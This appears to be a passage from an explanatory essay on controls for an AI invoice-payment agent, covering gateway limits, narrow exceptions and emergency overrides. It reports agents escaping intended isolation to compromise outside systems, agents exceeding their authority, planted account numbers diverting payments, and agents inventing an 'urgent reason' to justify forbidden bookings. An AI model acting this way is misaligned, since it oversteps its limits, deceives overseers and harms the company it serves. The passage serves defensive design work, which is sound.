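The conclusion is correct, and the party-relative definition of structural enforcement already allows for it. But the gateway still makes the limit depend on fewer decisions. If the limit is only an instruction in the prompt, the agent has to respect it in about 10,000 payments a year, after reading documents written by outsiders. With the gateway, the remaining procedure depends mainly on one or two administrators who might change the settings four times a year, and each change can leave a record.

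A hypothetical emergency tests this reply. At four o'clock on the last Friday of the quarter, the administrator finds that a failed update has removed 31 suppliers from the gateway's list. Two of them are threatening to stop deliveries, and the managing director is phoning him every ten minutes. The administrator can switch off the supplier check in a minute, and he means to switch it back on when he has fixed the list.

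- Having fewer people involved makes mistakes less likely, but it also puts all the pressure on one person, and everybody knows his phone number.
- The decision is rare, so he has no practice at it, and it affects every payment. If he forgets to restore the check for two weeks, about 400 payments go through without it. A clerk's bad approval would have affected one.
- A clear record helps only if he can't delete it and someone else reads it soon.

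The reply is fairly weak in this company. It becomes stronger if a colleague in another department has to approve the change, the check turns back on automatically at midnight, and the auditors get an alert. Even then, a colleague with the same deadline may approve the change without thinking.

A safe way to meet the deadline would probably help more. The gateway could let the head of finance sign for each of the 31 payments, as she did for the 7,000-euro invoice. At a minute each, this would take about half an hour, and every other payment would still get the full check.

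### When intended isolation failed

In 2026, agents under test reached systems outside their authorised scope, even though their developers had meant to isolate them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses the July incident, in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations compromised systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI. Some of the models' own safeguards were off, and no outside attacker was directing the agents.

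The isolation was meant to be structural, leaving the agents no way out. A control is structural only if it holds on every path open to the agent, so one successful escape shows that it isn't. A design document can't establish that a control is structural, because it covers only the paths its writers thought of. The term describes only what the builders intended until someone has seriously tried to get around the control.

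Passing a test is limited evidence too. If 300 independent attempts to get past a control all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that can keep trying would probably get through. The calculation also covers only attempts like those in the test, and a more capable model may try something new. A company should therefore say who tested a control, with which model and when, and repeat the test after any major change.

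Some people conclude from such incidents that no outside system can contain a capable agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the incident shows only that the implementation was incomplete, since its protections didn't cover indirect routes. This is reasonable, but one could say the same after any failure. Isolation that had withstood long and determined attempts by capable agents would be more convincing evidence.

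The paper also notes that containment is particularly difficult when it depends on large, general-purpose services. This is a reason to prefer the simplest controls, such as not giving the invoice agent a bank credential.

Explicit restrictions have one advantage over instructions, which is that removing a permission can't make a previously forbidden action possible, provided the enforcement works and the rules keep their meaning. Adding a policy to a prompt offers no such guarantee, and in the *SOCpilot* experiment it made Claude's plans worse.

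### Blocked work and broad exceptions

Strict rules also stop legitimate work. In one of the banking tasks that Yu and colleagues used, a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file. Their gate allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. This bill's account number appears only in the file, so the gate blocks the payment. The same rule stops an attacker who has planted another account number in the file, and the gate can't distinguish the two cases.

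In 288 attacked runs, no money went to the attacker's account, but in eight of them the attack diverted a payment to someone the account had paid before, which the rule allows. Without attacks, the agent completed 71% of its tasks with the gate and 79% without it. There were only 16 different tasks, so the difference could be due to chance.

Agents can usually do their work within strict limits, but they often fail to find a permitted way. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested eight models on 648 tasks, with four attempts per model at each task. For 86% of the tasks, at least one attempt succeeded without exceeding the agent's authority. Only about 5% of the tasks were completed solely by attempts that exceeded it. On average, only a third of the attempts at a task succeeded within the agent's authority.

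Refusals that tell the agent what to do next can help with this. Anand and colleagues found that agents often kept repeating a blocked call when they weren't told what to do instead. Their software names the missing step or suggests a permitted value. The invoice agent's gateway could reply that a payment needs the head of finance's signature, so that the agent requests the signature and moves on to the next invoice.

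If the refusals continue, people will want a broad exception. Suppose three suppliers regularly send invoices of about 8,000 euros, and the head of finance is tired of signing for them. The quickest solution is to raise the limit to 50,000 euros for all 60 suppliers. A narrower exception would raise it to 9,000 euros for those three suppliers for 90 days. This takes perhaps ten minutes longer to set up and leaves the limits for the other 57 suppliers unchanged.

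The software shouldn't make exceptions to hard rules by itself. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* says that when no option satisfies the hard rules, the system can ask for clarification, seek human approval for an exception or stop. It must not silently weigh a hard rule against speed or cost.

### Emergency overrides

Some exceptions can't wait for the person who usually approves them. Suppose a supplier won't deliver heating oil on a freezing Friday until it receives 8,000 euros, and the head of finance is on a plane. An emergency override lets someone else authorise the payment. Many hospitals similarly let doctors open a patient's file without the usual authorisation, but require them to justify it afterwards.

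A good override permits only what the emergency requires. For example, the deputy head of finance and one director could jointly authorise a single payment of up to 10,000 euros to a listed supplier, with the authorisation expiring after two hours. An override that switches off the whole gateway would be simpler to build, but every other payment that afternoon would go unchecked.

The agent shouldn't be able to declare an emergency. When Anand and colleagues tested agents on travel bookings, the agents often invented an "urgent reason" to book business class. The agent can report that a supplier is demanding payment, but a person should confirm this by calling the supplier at a number the company already has.

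Overrides become routine when they are easier than the normal procedure and nobody reviews them afterwards. The company should therefore count them and have someone who didn't sign the override review each one on the next working day, asking what would have happened if the company had waited. Two in a quarter may be real emergencies, but two a week suggest that the normal limit doesn't fit the business. The head of finance should then change the mandate openly, so that her staff don't get used to treating ordinary payments as emergencies.

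An override can be too difficult to use. If it takes an hour of forms, or if people get into trouble for using it honestly, they may share a password instead, and the log will then record the wrong person. Two signatures and a short explanation the next day are probably enough.

An override within the gateway is useless if the gateway has failed. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* warns that the software doing the work must not bypass a control system just because that system is unavailable. The company still has to pay its most urgent bills, and the safest way is for two employees to log in to the bank and make the payments by hand. At five minutes per payment, a normal day's 40 payments would take them more than three hours, so the company has a good reason to repair the gateway quickly.
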